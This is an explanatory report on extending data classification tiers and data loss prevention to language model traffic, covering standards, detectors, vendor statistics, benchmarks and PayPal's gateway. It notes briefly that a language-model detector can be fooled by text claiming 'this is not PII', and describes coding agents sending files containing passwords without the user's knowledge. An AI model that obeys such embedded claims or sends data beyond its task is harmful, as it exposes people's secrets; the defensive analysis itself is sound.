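# Applying data classification tiers and data loss prevention to language model traffic

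## What are data classification tiers, and what is language model traffic?

Data classification means sorting an organisation's information by the protection it needs. Organisations usually use an ordered scale of sensitivity, and each step is a tier. A common scale is public, internal, confidential and restricted. A press release would be public, and the terms of an unannounced merger would be restricted. Data loss prevention (DLP) software helps enforce the scale. It scans files, emails and web uploads for sensitive content or tier labels. When it finds either, it logs the event, warns the user, redacts the text or blocks the transfer.

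Data classification and data loss prevention (DLP) took shape around documents, databases and email. People at work now also send text to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Language model traffic is everything sent to or returned by such a model, including the question a person types, the earlier conversation, passages that software has fetched from company documents, and the generated answer. Vendors have extended their DLP products to this traffic. Microsoft says Purview, its data protection suite, can watch for sensitive data in assistants including Copilot, ChatGPT, Google Gemini and DeepSeek.

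### From harm to handling rule

A hypothetical company plans to close one of its plants. It needs to assign a classification tier to the chief operating officer's memo, which gives the closing date, the reasons and the names of the 40 employees who will lose their jobs.

The international guidance on how to choose one is ISO/IEC 27002, which India has adopted without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). Under this guidance every piece of information has an owner, a person or group who takes on the role when the information comes into being or arrives from outside. The owner answers for the tier, even after delegating the daily care of the information to somebody else. The tier can follow from the harm that disclosure would do, and the guidance offers a four-level example, which fits the usual names like this:

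- public: disclosure does no harm
- internal: it does slight damage to reputation or operations
- confidential: it has a significant effect on operations or business goals, but a short-term one
- restricted: it seriously affects long-term goals or threatens the organisation's survival

The chief operating officer settles on restricted, because an early leak could start a strike and scare off customers on whom the other plants depend. Another owner might defend confidential, on the ground that the damage would pass within a year. The example scale measures harm to the organisation, so the 40 employees count only so far as their anger or their lawsuits would hurt the company. (China's grading rules start from harm to national security, the economy and the public.)

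The next step is to label the information with its tier. The label on a digital file is usually metadata, often with a visible header or footer as well. An organisation may leave non-confidential material unlabelled to save work. Labels also carry a small risk, mentioned in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, of showing a thief which files are worth stealing.

Handling rules then state what the tier permits and forbids. For the memo, the rules might be that only people on a named list may read it, that it stays in the company's own storage, and that every copy gets the same protection as the original. *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, advises organisations to define the classifications separately from these rules. Classifications tend to stay the same, while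 protections change with the technology that holds the data. Keeping the two separate lets a company write a new rule about chatbots without reclassifying any files.

Auditors certify organisations against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27001, which turns the guidance into requirements. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) requires an inventory of information and its owners (control 5.9), documented handling rules (5.10), classification (5.12), labelling procedures (5.13) and transfer rules (5.14). Control 8.12 requires "data leakage prevention", another name for DLP, on systems, networks and devices that process, store or transmit sensitive information. None of these controls prescribes a number of tiers.

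### Tier and category

A tier records how sensitive information is, while a category records what kind of information it is, such as health data, payroll or source code. The two vary independently. For example, a hospital's monthly count of flu cases and one patient's HIV result are both health data but belong in very different tiers. The closure memo has one tier, restricted, and at least two categories, business plans and personnel data.

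Organisations need both a tier and a category for their data, because many legal duties attach to the category. Newhouse and colleagues point out in their 2023 draft that staff cannot tell from the label "sensitive data" which protections apply, whereas the label "protected health information" lets them keep certain records from going to certain business partners. Finer categories take more work to assign, though, and the draft leaves each organisation to decide how fine to make them.

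A later NIST project shows how much classification schemes can vary, and why a label means little to anyone who doesn't know the scheme behind it. In *Data Classification Practices*, Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026) ran commercial tools on the same 25,884 files, which they had generated from fictitious patient records. With the ActiveNav product, they combined three categories with three levels to make nine labels, from "Privacy Low" to "Health Information High". It labeled 12,431 files Privacy High and 10,363 Health Information High. With IBM's product, they put all twelve types of data in the files, from names to billing numbers, into the single category "sensitive personal". With the Thales product, they used three categories (personal, medical, financial) and one sensitivity level, restricted. The project did not set out to check the labels for errors, so the counts are not evidence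 of accuracy.

### Impact levels and the high-water mark

US federal agencies use three levels instead of four. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), better known as FIPS 199, bases them on the harm that could follow from a loss of confidentiality (somebody discloses the information), integrity (somebody alters or destroys it) or availability (people cannot reach it). The impact is low if the adverse effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. FIPS 199 counts harm to individuals as well as to the organisation, so harm to the 40 employees would itself count towards the memo's rating.

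Each type of information gets three ratings. In one of the standard's examples, a law enforcement agency's investigative files rate high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. Information on a public website has no confidentiality rating, but it rates moderate for integrity because a forged page could do real damage. The four-tier scale in the memo example is based only on the confidentiality rating, as is most of DLP.

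A computer system usually holds several types of information, and FIPS 199 rates the system by the high-water mark: a collection takes the highest level of anything in it. For each objective *o*, and over all information types *t* on the system,

impact(system, *o*) = max over *t* of impact(*t*, *o*), and never less than low.

NIST gives the example of a purchasing system that holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability, and routine administrative information, rated low on all three. The system takes the higher rating for each, so it is rated moderate, moderate and low. Managers may raise a rating above what this formula gives. In another example, a power plant's control system holds routine paperwork and sensor data that don't need to be confidential, so the formula rates the system low for confidentiality. The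 managers raise that rating to moderate because an outsider who learned how the system works could exploit that knowledge.

The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to rate each record separately. However, a shared folder that contains the closure memo and 200 canteen menus becomes restricted as a whole. The ISO/IEC guidance describes systems that work this way and label individual items only on export.

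### How DLP finds sensitive content

Security staff distinguish three states of data. The memo is at rest in storage, in use while somebody has it open and copies from it, and in motion while it crosses a network as an attachment or upload. A prompt can pass through all three within seconds. It is in use while the manager types or pastes it, in motion once the manager submits it, and at rest once it is stored. Microsoft, for example, stores prompts and responses in the user's mailbox. Different parts of a DLP product cover these stages. Software on the laptop controls copying and pasting, while in a Microsoft demonstration the browser blocks text typed by hand into DeepSeek when the presenter submits it.

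When a rule matches, the software can show a warning, block the action but let the user override this with a written reason, or block it outright. It can also quarantine a stored file. Microsoft advises administrators to run each new rule in simulation to see what it would block before it interrupts anyone's work.

A rule may check only the label. If there is no label, the software has to inspect the content, which it can do with four kinds of detector.

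Pattern matching is the simplest detection method. A regular expression, which formally describes the shape of a string, finds anything that looks like a card number or a phone number, and nearby keywords ("Visa", "expires") make the match more credible. Some numbers also contain a checksum, a digit calculated from the others. To check a payment card number, the software doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The total must be divisible by 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes, but changing the last digit to 2 gives 31, which fails. A random string of 16 digits still passes one time in ten. US Social Security numbers have no checksum, so the detector relies on the surrounding words.

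Exact matching looks for particular values rather than anything that fits a general pattern. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes how an organisation supplies a table of real records, up to 100 million rows, and uploads only salted hashes of them (scrambled values that nobody can practically turn back into the originals). The software finds a candidate by its pattern, such as an employee number, then hashes it and checks whether the hash is in the table. It then looks nearby for supporting values from the same row, such as a surname or date of birth. Because the main value has to follow a pattern, an employee number in the memo example could start a match, while a name could only support one.

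A document fingerprint covers a whole text. Microsoft built its version for forms. For example, an administrator uploads an empty patent application, the software reduces its characteristic wording to a hash, and DLP then recognises copies that people have filled in. The administrator can require between 30% and 90% of the text to match, or require an exact match, which fails on any deviation. Microsoft warns that even converting a file to a newer format can prevent an exact match. Skyhigh Security's *About Enhanced Index Document Matching (IDM) Fingerprints* describes fingerprinting an organisation's actual confidential documents, which is the variant that suits the closure memo.

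Trained classifiers learn a category from examples. Microsoft explains that the organisation supplies one set of documents that certainly belong to the category and another set that certainly do not, and the software then predicts whether a new item belongs. In the 2023 draft, Newhouse and colleagues call machine learning apparently the most capable automatic method, but say that it is complex to set up and needs training data for every class. Some categories have few examples to train on, such as plant closure plans at a company that has closed only two plants.

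### One request, taken apart

Suppose a manager on the memo's list of readers asks the company's assistant about the closure. The model receives much more text than the manager typed.

| Part | Where it comes from | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions from the developer or administrator | Answer from company documents, and keep it short |
| User prompt | The person at the keyboard | Who on my team does the closure affect, and what can I tell them? |
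| Conversation history | Earlier turns, which the application adds again | A question about notice periods, with its answer |
| Retrieved context | Passages that a search system fetches from documents | Two paragraphs of the restricted memo and a page of the internal severance policy |
| Tool results | Data from other software that the model has called | Start dates and salaries of three employees, from the personnel database |
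| Answer | The model | A paragraph that names the three and gives the closing month |
| Log | The application, the employer or the model's provider | The prompt, the answer and references to the files |

The model receives the first five parts as one continuous text. It has no memory between calls, so the application resends the earlier turns each time and may also resend the passages from the memo. Using a tool adds another call. The model outputs a request for the personnel data, and the application fetches them and sends a second call containing everything from the first plus the salaries. All of this goes to a destination, which is a particular model service with its own contract, location and data retention terms.

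Microsoft logs when and how a person used an AI application, which stored files the application opened, and any sensitivity labels on those files. The log remains after the conversation ends, so an investigator could see that an answer drew on a restricted memo.

### What the practice takes for granted

Some of the problems with classifying free text predate language models. The 2023 NIST draft called unstructured text the greatest challenge for classification, and listed keeping labels attached to data as it moves among the largest. But tiers and DLP also rest on a few assumptions that a memo in an ordinary folder mostly satisfies, and model traffic calls each of them into question at a specific point.

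A classification label has to apply to something with clear boundaries. The draft's examples of what organisations classify are databases, documents, webpages and services, all of which have such boundaries. The manager's request combines parts from different tiers and exists as a whole only for the length of one call, after which its parts remain in the log and in the next request. The company could label the passage, the request, the conversation or the log. The high-water mark would make the request restricted, but whether the answer inherits that tier is a separate question. Portion marking, where each section of a document carries its own label, is a partial precedent, although Newhouse and colleagues list that too among the open difficulties.

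The information also needs an owner who knows it well enough to judge the harm. The chief operating officer owns the memo. The assistant's answer has several possible owners: the manager who asked, the chief operating officer whose facts it repeats, the personnel department whose data it adds, and the team that runs the assistant. Under the ISO/IEC guidance, information should have an owner as soon as it is created, and an assistant creates a new text with every reply.

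Classification tiers also assume that content changes slowly enough for its tier to stay accurate. The NIST draft recommends that organisations monitor documents for changes, but it also notes that many edits to a file don't affect its classification. In contrast, a single message can move a whole conversation from internal to restricted, as happens here when the manager turns from notice periods to the closure. Events outside the conversation can also change how sensitive its contents are. When the company announces the closure, the date stops being secret, but the salaries in the same log remain secret.

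The four detectors rely to different degrees on near-verbatim copying. A fingerprint needs a good part of the original wording. Exact matching and patterns need only a value in its usual form, so they can find an employee number whatever the surrounding sentence says. But the assistant may write that three people on the manager's team will be out of work by spring, which discloses the plan without using a phrase from the memo or a number from the database. A trained classifier depends least on the exact words.

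## How much sensitive data is in prompts, and how well does DLP find it?

Most published figures on sensitive data in prompts come from companies that sell DLP and count with their own detectors. The figures range from about 1% of prompts to almost 40% of interactions. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each company counts and what it calls sensitive.

### What the vendors count

Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) analyses a year of data movements at 222 organisations. Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) covers one quarter of prompts and uploaded files, and Security Boulevard's *Massive Amounts of Sensitive Data Being Shared with GenAI Tools* (2026) describes Harmonic's count for the whole of 2025. Netskope and Zscaler inspect their customers' traffic in their own clouds and log each breach of a customer's data policy. Netskope published one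 count in its annual threat report for 2026 and another in an AI report that runs to July 2026. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) gives Zscaler's totals.

| Source and period | What it counted | What counts as sensitive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven, 2025 | Interactions with AI tools, including prompts and copy-paste actions | Whatever the customer's own rules mark as sensitive | 39.7% |
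| Harmonic Security, April to June 2025 | 1 million prompts and 20,000 files | Content that the firm's detector flags | 4.37% of prompts, 22% of files |
| Security Boulevard on Harmonic, 2025 | 22.4 million prompts | Company-sensitive content that the detector flags | 2.6% (579,000) |
| Netskope, 2025 | 18,000 prompts a month at the average organisation | Breaches of the customer's data policy | 223 a month |
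| Netskope, mid-2026 | 4,731 prompts a week at the average organisation | The same | 69 a week |
| Palmer on Zscaler, 2025 | 989.3 billion AI transactions of every kind | Breaches of DLP policy | 410 million on ChatGPT |

Cyberhaven's 39.7% figure depends on its customers' rules, and the company leaves out only the customers that mark everything as sensitive. An organisation whose rules cover every sales email will show a high share even if leaking most of those emails would do little harm. Sales data was the largest named category of data going into AI tools, at 14.5%, ahead of research (10.7%) and source code (8.3%). The figure is best read as the share of interactions in which employees use material that their employer has marked, which could start at the internal tier on a four-tier scale.

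The share of prompts that Harmonic classes as sensitive has fallen with each release. Campus Technology's *Study* (2025) reported in January that 8.5% of prompts posed a potential risk, and the later figures are 4.37% and 2.6%. The share of files containing sensitive data rose from 22% to 26.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Harmonic Security's *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data*. In the January study, customer data made up 45.8% of the risky prompts and sensitive code 5.6%, but code led the full-year count with 30%, followed by legal text at 22.3%. Employees are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in a year, so a change in the firm's customers or categories probably explains part of the drop.

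One comparison inside the full-year data is more useful, because a single detector produced both sides of it. Watson (2026), in *ChatGPT drives bulk of enterprise generative AI data risk*, reports that ChatGPT received 43.9% of the prompts and accounted for 71.2% of the exposures. If each exposure is one sensitive prompt, about 4.2% of ChatGPT prompts were sensitive, against 1.3% of prompts to everything else. (Watson puts the number of tools in the study at 671, and Security Boulevard at six.)

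Netskope's figures work out to 1.2% of prompts breaching data policy in 2025 and 1.5% in mid-2026. These shares are rough because they are calculated from medians, and the organisation with the median number of prompts may not have the median number of breaches. They are probably also too low because, according to Netskope, half of all organisations had no enforceable data policy for AI applications in 2025, and so had no policy against which to record breaches. The year-on-year trend is hard to interpret. Breaches rose from 44 to 69 a week while prompts tripled, so the share of prompts in breach halved, but Netskope attributes most of the extra prompts to automatic requests from software agents, which increase the total.

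Zscaler's total is the hardest to use. A 99% rise to 410 million breaches on ChatGPT implies about 206 million in 2024. But Claremont Graduate University's *New Release* (2025), which summarizes Zscaler's earlier report, gives 4.2 million breaches in 2024 for all AI applications. The implied ChatGPT figure is 49 times that total, so the two reports' figures cannot measure the same thing.

Surveys don't rely on detectors, but they depend on what people notice and admit. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too* (Coker, 2026) covers a survey by the security firm BlackFog, in which 47% of security leaders said they had experienced an exposure of sensitive data through an AI tool. Only 48% could produce any record of the types of data that had left through such tools, so some of those who reported no exposure may have missed one. ASIS International summarises a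 poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, in which 43% said they share sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. Neither figure measures how often sensitive data is exposed or shared.

Many companies banned chatbots after incidents such as Samsung's exposure of data through ChatGPT in 2023, which *Shadow AI Data Exfiltration Crisis Worsens Despite Industry Bans* describes. In BlackFog's survey, 77% of the incidents involved a tool that the company had approved, so a ban on unapproved tools would not have prevented them.

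### What people tell chatbots

Academic studies of conversation logs come from researchers with no product to sell, but they mostly cover personal use. Early studies drew on public collections such as WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to share them. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that researchers found email addresses, health conditions, passport numbers and locations in these collections. Heavy users dominate WildChat, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), so its sample is skewed.

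*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a language model to classify messages in people's chat histories and found personal information in 34.5% of them (428,865 messages). People kept disclosing it throughout their histories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) classified 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and found explicit personal health information in about 21%.

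A third of messages is far more than Harmonic's 2.6% of prompts, and much of the gap comes from different definitions. The first study counts a person's job, education or location as personal information. A corporate detector that did the same would flag much ordinary work. Deciding what counts can also take fine judgement. The researchers read a sample of 200 messages themselves, and judged that a description of fear did not amount to a diagnosis and that a first-person riddle disclosed nothing about its teller.

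WildChat's creators used automated procedures to remove names, email addresses and other personal details before publishing the conversations. Other researchers then found sensitive data that the procedures had missed, and the creators had to clean the collection again.

### Why the same date can be harmless or sensitive

Whether a date or number is sensitive depends on the words around it. A regular expression gives the same result for "the canteen closes on 14 March" and "the plant closes on 14 March", but only the second discloses the content of the restricted memo. Similarly, 40217 may be an employee number, an order number or the price of a machine. Sensitivity sometimes also depends on facts that the text does not contain, such as whether the company has already announced the plant closure.

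Detectors differ in how much of the surrounding text they use. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares three common designs. The spaCy toolkit has a trained model that classifies each word using the words on either side. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, uses patterns to find structured values and a model such as spaCy's to find names and places. The third design is a general language model prompted to list the personal data in a text.

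Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of sensitive items that it finds. *SurrogateShield* (2026) tested Presidio on 1,124 queries and measured a precision of 50.78% for dates of birth. Presidio's date rule fires on every date, so about half of these alarms were for other dates, such as meetings and deadlines.

People who label test data run into the same ambiguity. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, examined a widely used AI4Privacy benchmark that labels the string in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though nothing in the sentence indicates a passport. They had a language model relabel the data under the rule that an ambiguous string needs support from its context. In five categories, including passport, tax and credit card numbers, 59% to 86% of all positive examples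 were positive only under the original labels. Words that name the category, such as "passport", appeared in 54.2% of the examples that both sets of labels accepted and in 0.24% of those that only the original labels accepted. A detector's score on such a benchmark partly measures how well it has learned the labellers' habits.

Their rule is also open to dispute. Two other language models reviewed a sample of these disagreements and agreed with the new labels in about 70% of cases. The rest included sentences where the only clue was a less common national format, such as a Swiss social security number in a request for help.

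Paraphrase causes a different failure. Suppose the manager types, "One of our sites shuts after Easter and I lose three people. How do I break it to them?" Patterns, exact matching and fingerprints have nothing to match, as with the assistant's reworded answer, yet anyone at the company who reads the prompt learns that a plant is closing. A classifier trained on closure plans might catch it, but it might also flag a manager who asks about a competitor's closure in the news. Paraphrasing no longer takes skill either, since an approved assistant will reword a memo in seconds.

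### Scores by type of data

Benchmarks of personal-data detectors show the same divide between values with a fixed form and values that need interpretation. Many report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) evaluates a pipeline that combines rules with a small model, and *PIIBench* (2026) evaluates eight systems on a merged corpus.

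| Type of data | Detector | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Rules in the pipeline | *GLiNER Guard* | F1 100% |
| Bank card number | Rules in the pipeline | *GLiNER Guard* | F1 95.5% |
| Russian tax number | Rules in the pipeline | *GLiNER Guard* | F1 88% |
| Date of birth | Presidio | *SurrogateShield* | precision 50.78% |
| Location | Presidio | *PIIBench* | F1 30.7% |
| Date | Presidio | *PIIBench* | F1 13.3% |
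| Credit card number | Presidio | *PIIBench* | F1 0% (23 examples) |

The two card-number results suggest that a detector's accuracy depends heavily on the data. Rules written for a test's own formats do very well on it, while general rules can fail completely on somebody else's data. Across all types in *PIIBench*, Presidio had a precision of 15% and a recall of 13%, which was still the best F1 of the eight systems. The test is strict because a detector has to get both the type and the exact boundaries of each item right. One system built for financial text had a precision of 70% but a recall of only 2%.

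Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, measured detection by sensitivity level, which is closer to what a tier system needs. They generated records in 25 languages and marked every item as high, medium or low sensitivity. High covers the GDPR's special categories, such as religion and health, along with criminal offences and dates of birth. Names and account numbers are medium, and a city or job title is low. They ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records. Presidio found 23% of the low-sensitivity items and 7% of the high ones. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model built for this task, found 57% of the high items, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%.

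No regular expression describes a religion or an illness, so the rule-based detector, Presidio, did worst on the data with the strictest legal protection. It also found only 2% of partial mentions, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of a number, while GPT-4.1 found 78% and Claude found 84%. The records are synthetic and dense, with about 24 items each, so the percentages will not carry over to office prompts, but this does not explain such a wide gap between the designs. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) reports a similar result for passwords and keys. TruffleHog, a pattern-based scanner for secrets, identified four true credentials in 300 test comments, along with numerous false ones.

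Sensitivity levels were also the hardest thing in *REDACT* for people to judge. Two annotators who checked 510 items agreed on the level 90.5% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement because so many items had the same level. The usual statistic for agreement beyond chance was 0.25, where 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed on the type of data 99.1% of the time. These results favour DLP rules based on the type of data over rules that require the software to choose a tier.

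A company that used GPT-4.1 to detect sensitive data would have to send every prompt to an outside provider before knowing whether the prompt was allowed to leave the company. Large language models are also slow and expensive for filtering all traffic. Hsu and Berlin trained a much smaller model, with 141 million parameters, on 1.12 million relabelled examples and compared it with three larger detectors. To imitate real use, they adjusted each detector until it raised few alarms on 100,000 WildChat conversations. At that setting, their model had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under their own labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones. It covers twelve kinds of identifier, all of them numbers or addresses with some fixed form, and does not cover names, diagnoses or business plans.

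There is less evidence on how well DLP finds company secrets. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter with three stages: patterns, a model that recognises names in context, and a comparison with a map of the company's internal concepts. The paper's introduction reports 92% precision, 87% recall and a false alarm rate below 12%, but its results table is much less favourable. On synthetic prompts from healthcare, finance and business, the filter found 68.2% of the sensitive ones, with 40.5% precision, and raised an alarm on 78.6% of the harmless ones. Patterns alone found just as many sensitive prompts with fewer false alarms. Plain keyword blocking found all of them, with 61.1% precision.

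The percentages are consistent with a test of only 50 prompts, 22 sensitive and 28 harmless, which is too few to rank the methods reliably. In a separate test on personal data, removing either the name model or the concept map left recall at 70%, while removing the patterns cut it to 15%. Desai and colleagues say that on the business prompts, the name model and concept map mainly helped detect risks that depend on context. They attribute the false alarms to internal project names that appeared in innocent contexts.

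### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose employees at the company with the closure memo send 100,000 prompts a day, of which 2% are sensitive, in line with the Harmonic and Netskope figures. The detector catches 90% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. Both rates are better than most of those above.

- Of the 2,000 sensitive prompts, it catches 1,800 and misses 200.
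- Of the 98,000 harmless prompts, it flags 2,940.
- Of the 4,740 alarms in all, 1,800 are right, or 38%.

In general, if *s* is the share of prompts that are sensitive, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate,

precision = *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*)).

Harmless prompts outnumber sensitive ones by 49 to 1, so even a 3% false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. For 90% of alarms to be correct at the same recall, the company would have to cut that rate to about 0.2%.

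The share of alarms that are false rises as sensitive data gets rarer, and the highest tier is usually the rarest. If one prompt in a thousand contains restricted material, the same detector produces 90 true alarms and 2,997 false ones a day, so 3% of its alarms are right. Precision looks much higher on test sets because they contain a far larger share of sensitive material than real traffic does. This detector's precision would be 97% on a test set that is half sensitive.

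The example also shows why vendors' counts are hard to interpret. The software would flag 4.74% of prompts at this company, more than twice the true share of sensitive prompts. With the same 3% false-alarm rate, it would flag 3% of prompts at a company with no sensitive ones. Readers can't estimate the amount of sensitive data from the share of flagged prompts without knowing the detector's error rates.

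A second check on flagged prompts helps a good deal, which is why Hsu and Berlin propose their small model as a first stage. If a slower detector checked only the 4,740 alarms, kept 95% of the true ones and dismissed 90% of the false ones, 1,710 true and 294 false alarms would remain. Of those remaining alarms, 85% would be correct, but 90 more sensitive prompts would be missed. A second stage also cannot recover the 200 sensitive prompts that the first one missed.

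The false-alarm rate matters most when the software blocks prompts. Logging 2,940 false alarms wastes an analyst's time, but blocking those prompts interrupts people who have done nothing wrong, and some of them will switch to a personal account that the company cannot see. In Cyberhaven's 2025 data, 32.3% of ChatGPT use and 58.2% of Claude use was through personal accounts.

### Where the software reads the prompt

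Microsoft supplies both Microsoft 365 Copilot and its DLP, so the check runs inside the product. Microsoft (2025) announced that administrators can stop Copilot from processing prompts that match chosen sensitive information types, its name for detectors of particular kinds of value. Copilot then gives no answer and does not use the text to search the web or company files. General release was due in the spring of 2026. The announcement mentions built-in and custom information types but no trained classifiers, so a prompt that describes the closure in ordinary words would probably pass. The check covers only Copilot, so the company needs another control in the browser, on the laptop or on the network to catch text pasted into ChatGPT in a browser.

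The network company Cloudflare built a control of that last kind. Its paper *Beyond the ban* (2025) describes how the control handles web traffic to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. The software first has to identify the application and what the user is doing, because each service formats prompts differently and doesn't publish the format. It then extracts the prompt and reassembles the model's answer from streamed fragments. Several models sort the prompt into topics. Presidio looks for personal data, a second model looks for attacks, and Llama 3 70B handles everything else.

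Cloudflare distinguishes the content of a prompt from its intent. A user who gives a home address to find the nearest grocery store discloses personal data. Asking for Jane Doe's address and date of birth discloses little, but the intent is to obtain personal data. An ordinary DLP rule would miss this second request because the sensitive values appear only in the answer. An administrator can block such requests from engineers and allow them from HR.

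A prompt's claims about its own data can mislead a language model used as a detector, a weakness that pattern matching doesn't have. Cloudflare warns that Llama can let a customer's address through if it is followed by the words "this is not PII" (personally identifiable information). The company reports response times for its models, mostly under a second, but not precision or recall.

### PayPal's gateway

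The payments company PayPal sends its traffic to outside models through a single gateway, which Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, describe in detail. In September 2026 it served more than 12,000 developers and handled about 200 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, each day. A request that needs inspection goes through these steps:

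1. An application sends the request with an internal PayPal credential. It holds no key to any outside provider.
2. The gateway holds the complete request, identifies the caller and checks whether the caller may use the model.
3. Pattern rules and a purpose-trained detection model examine the text. PayPal runs both on its own systems, so no vendor sees the text before the check.
4. If they find something, the gateway blocks the request, redacts the passage or pseudonymises it, depending on the policy for that use case. Redaction masks or deletes the value. Pseudonymisation replaces it with a realistic substitute in the same format.
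5. If the check cannot finish, the gateway does not send the request.
6. The provider's model answers. Where the gateway has used substitutes, it puts the original values back before the application receives the answer.

Refusing requests when the detector fails is the cautious choice, but it means a detector outage also takes down every application that depends on it. PayPal makes the opposite choice for its usage statistics, so a failure there never stops a request.

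PayPal classifies each use case, such as a customer-service assistant, instead of having the gateway assign a tier to each prompt. That classification determines whether inspection happens at all and how many false alarms are tolerable. This avoids most of the difficulty of judging free text one message at a time, but it relies on people using each application for its intended purpose. An employee who pasted the closure memo into an application for drafting advertisements would be subject only to the company's policy for advertisements.

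Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that detection is probabilistic and that its accuracy varies by type of data, but they publish no rates. They say DLP reduces exposure but cannot guarantee that no sensitive value gets out. In their speed test, the gateway added 4 milliseconds to a typical request. The test covered identification, routing and rewriting, but not the detection model.

### What redaction does to the task

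Removing a value from a prompt protects it but also prevents the model from doing any task that needs it. Sasidharan and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot apply an age-based rule when the date is masked. A similar problem arises in the closure example, where the manager asks how much notice an employee is due. The policy grants one week for each full year of service, and the employee started in June 2014. If that date is masked, the model can explain the rule but cannot calculate the notice.

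Pseudonymisation looks like the better option here, because the model receives a complete sentence and the user gets the real names back. *SurrogateShield* reports that one such system kept every known personal value in 1,124 queries from reaching the model and left no substitutes in the answers users saw. Neither result measures whether the answers were correct.

When the model has to calculate with a date, a realistic substitute may well be no better than a mask. Suppose the gateway changes June 2014 to June 2019. In December 2026 the model counts seven full years and answers "seven weeks", when the right answer is twelve. The gateway reverses only its own substitutes, and "seven" is not one of them, so the manager receives a confident wrong answer with the employee's real name in it. A masked date would at least have prompted a question. Shifting every date in a request by the same number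 of days would preserve the intervals between those dates, but not the interval between each date and today.

Replacing sensitive values with substitutes works best when a value only identifies someone or something, as in a letter to a customer or a summary of a complaint. Substitution protects only the values the detector finds. If a prompt says that an employee is the only welder on the night shift, changing her name does little to hide her identity, and the text may still count as personal data under the GDPR.

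### Files that nobody pasted

Much of DLP for prompts is designed for people who type, paste or upload data, but coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, choose what to send. Netskope found Claude Code at 75% of organisations and Codex at 58% in mid-2026, up from under 1% each a year earlier. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026), a mid-year update, reports that 55.5% of developers used a coding assistant in June, down from a peak of 60.5% in May.

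Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a test fails. The agent opens the project files that look relevant and adds their contents to its next request. One of them is a configuration file containing the password to the personnel database. The developer typed only a harmless sentence and may never learn that the password left the company. DLP rules that monitor the clipboard or the browser would miss it, because the agent used neither.

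Such secrets are common. The passwords and keys in Netskope's policy breaches typically sit inside source code or configuration files that a person or agent has sent to an AI application. Keys with a fixed prefix and length are among the easier things to detect, provided that the software can inspect the traffic. A gateway like PayPal's can, because an agent's requests have to pass through it to reach a model. BlackFog's survey suggests that many companies lack this coverage, since 56% of security leaders said that autonomous agents fall outside their existing controls.

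Agents also make incident counts harder to interpret. An agent resends its earlier context with every step, so one password in one file can appear in dozens of requests within a few minutes. Software that counts requests rather than distinct secrets would record dozens of breaches instead of one.

Choosing how to respond to a detection is also harder. Blocking a request partway through a task can leave the code half changed. If the gateway masks the password instead, an agent that rewrites the configuration file may save the mask in place of the password, which breaks the program. A reversible substitute avoids this only if the gateway restores the original password in the instructions the agent receives back, not just in text meant for a person to read.

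## Which models may receive which tier?

Traditional handling rules, like those for the closure memo, name readers and storage places. A manager on the memo's list of readers who pastes it into a chatbot had every right to open it, but has now sent it to another company. tianpan.co's *Prompt-Eligibility*, an essay on a software blog, separates permission to read data from permission to send them to a model. Permission to send depends on the destination as well as the data:

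action = *f*(tier, destination).

In the essay's example, an employee's home address may go to a model on the company's own servers or to a model in Microsoft's cloud under a zero-retention agreement. It may not go to OpenAI's public API, even if the company has an enterprise contract with OpenAI for a different product.

A provider's name is therefore too little information about a destination. One provider may sell personal accounts, company accounts and API access on different terms, and in 2026 the terms also began to differ between models.

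### Terms to check

Companies often check first whether the provider trains on their text, because a model trained on a prompt might later repeat it. OpenAI may train on conversations in personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Even then, if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on that whole conversation. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets similar terms for personal Gemini accounts, where turning off a setting called Keep Activity stops the training. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a general Microsoft privacy statement that also allows Microsoft to train its models on people's data. An employer usually can't see which settings its staff have chosen on their personal accounts.

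Business services, by contrast, do not train on customer content by default. OpenAI does not train on content from its business plans or its API unless the customer opts in, and Google makes the same commitment for Workspace, its office suite for organisations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission.

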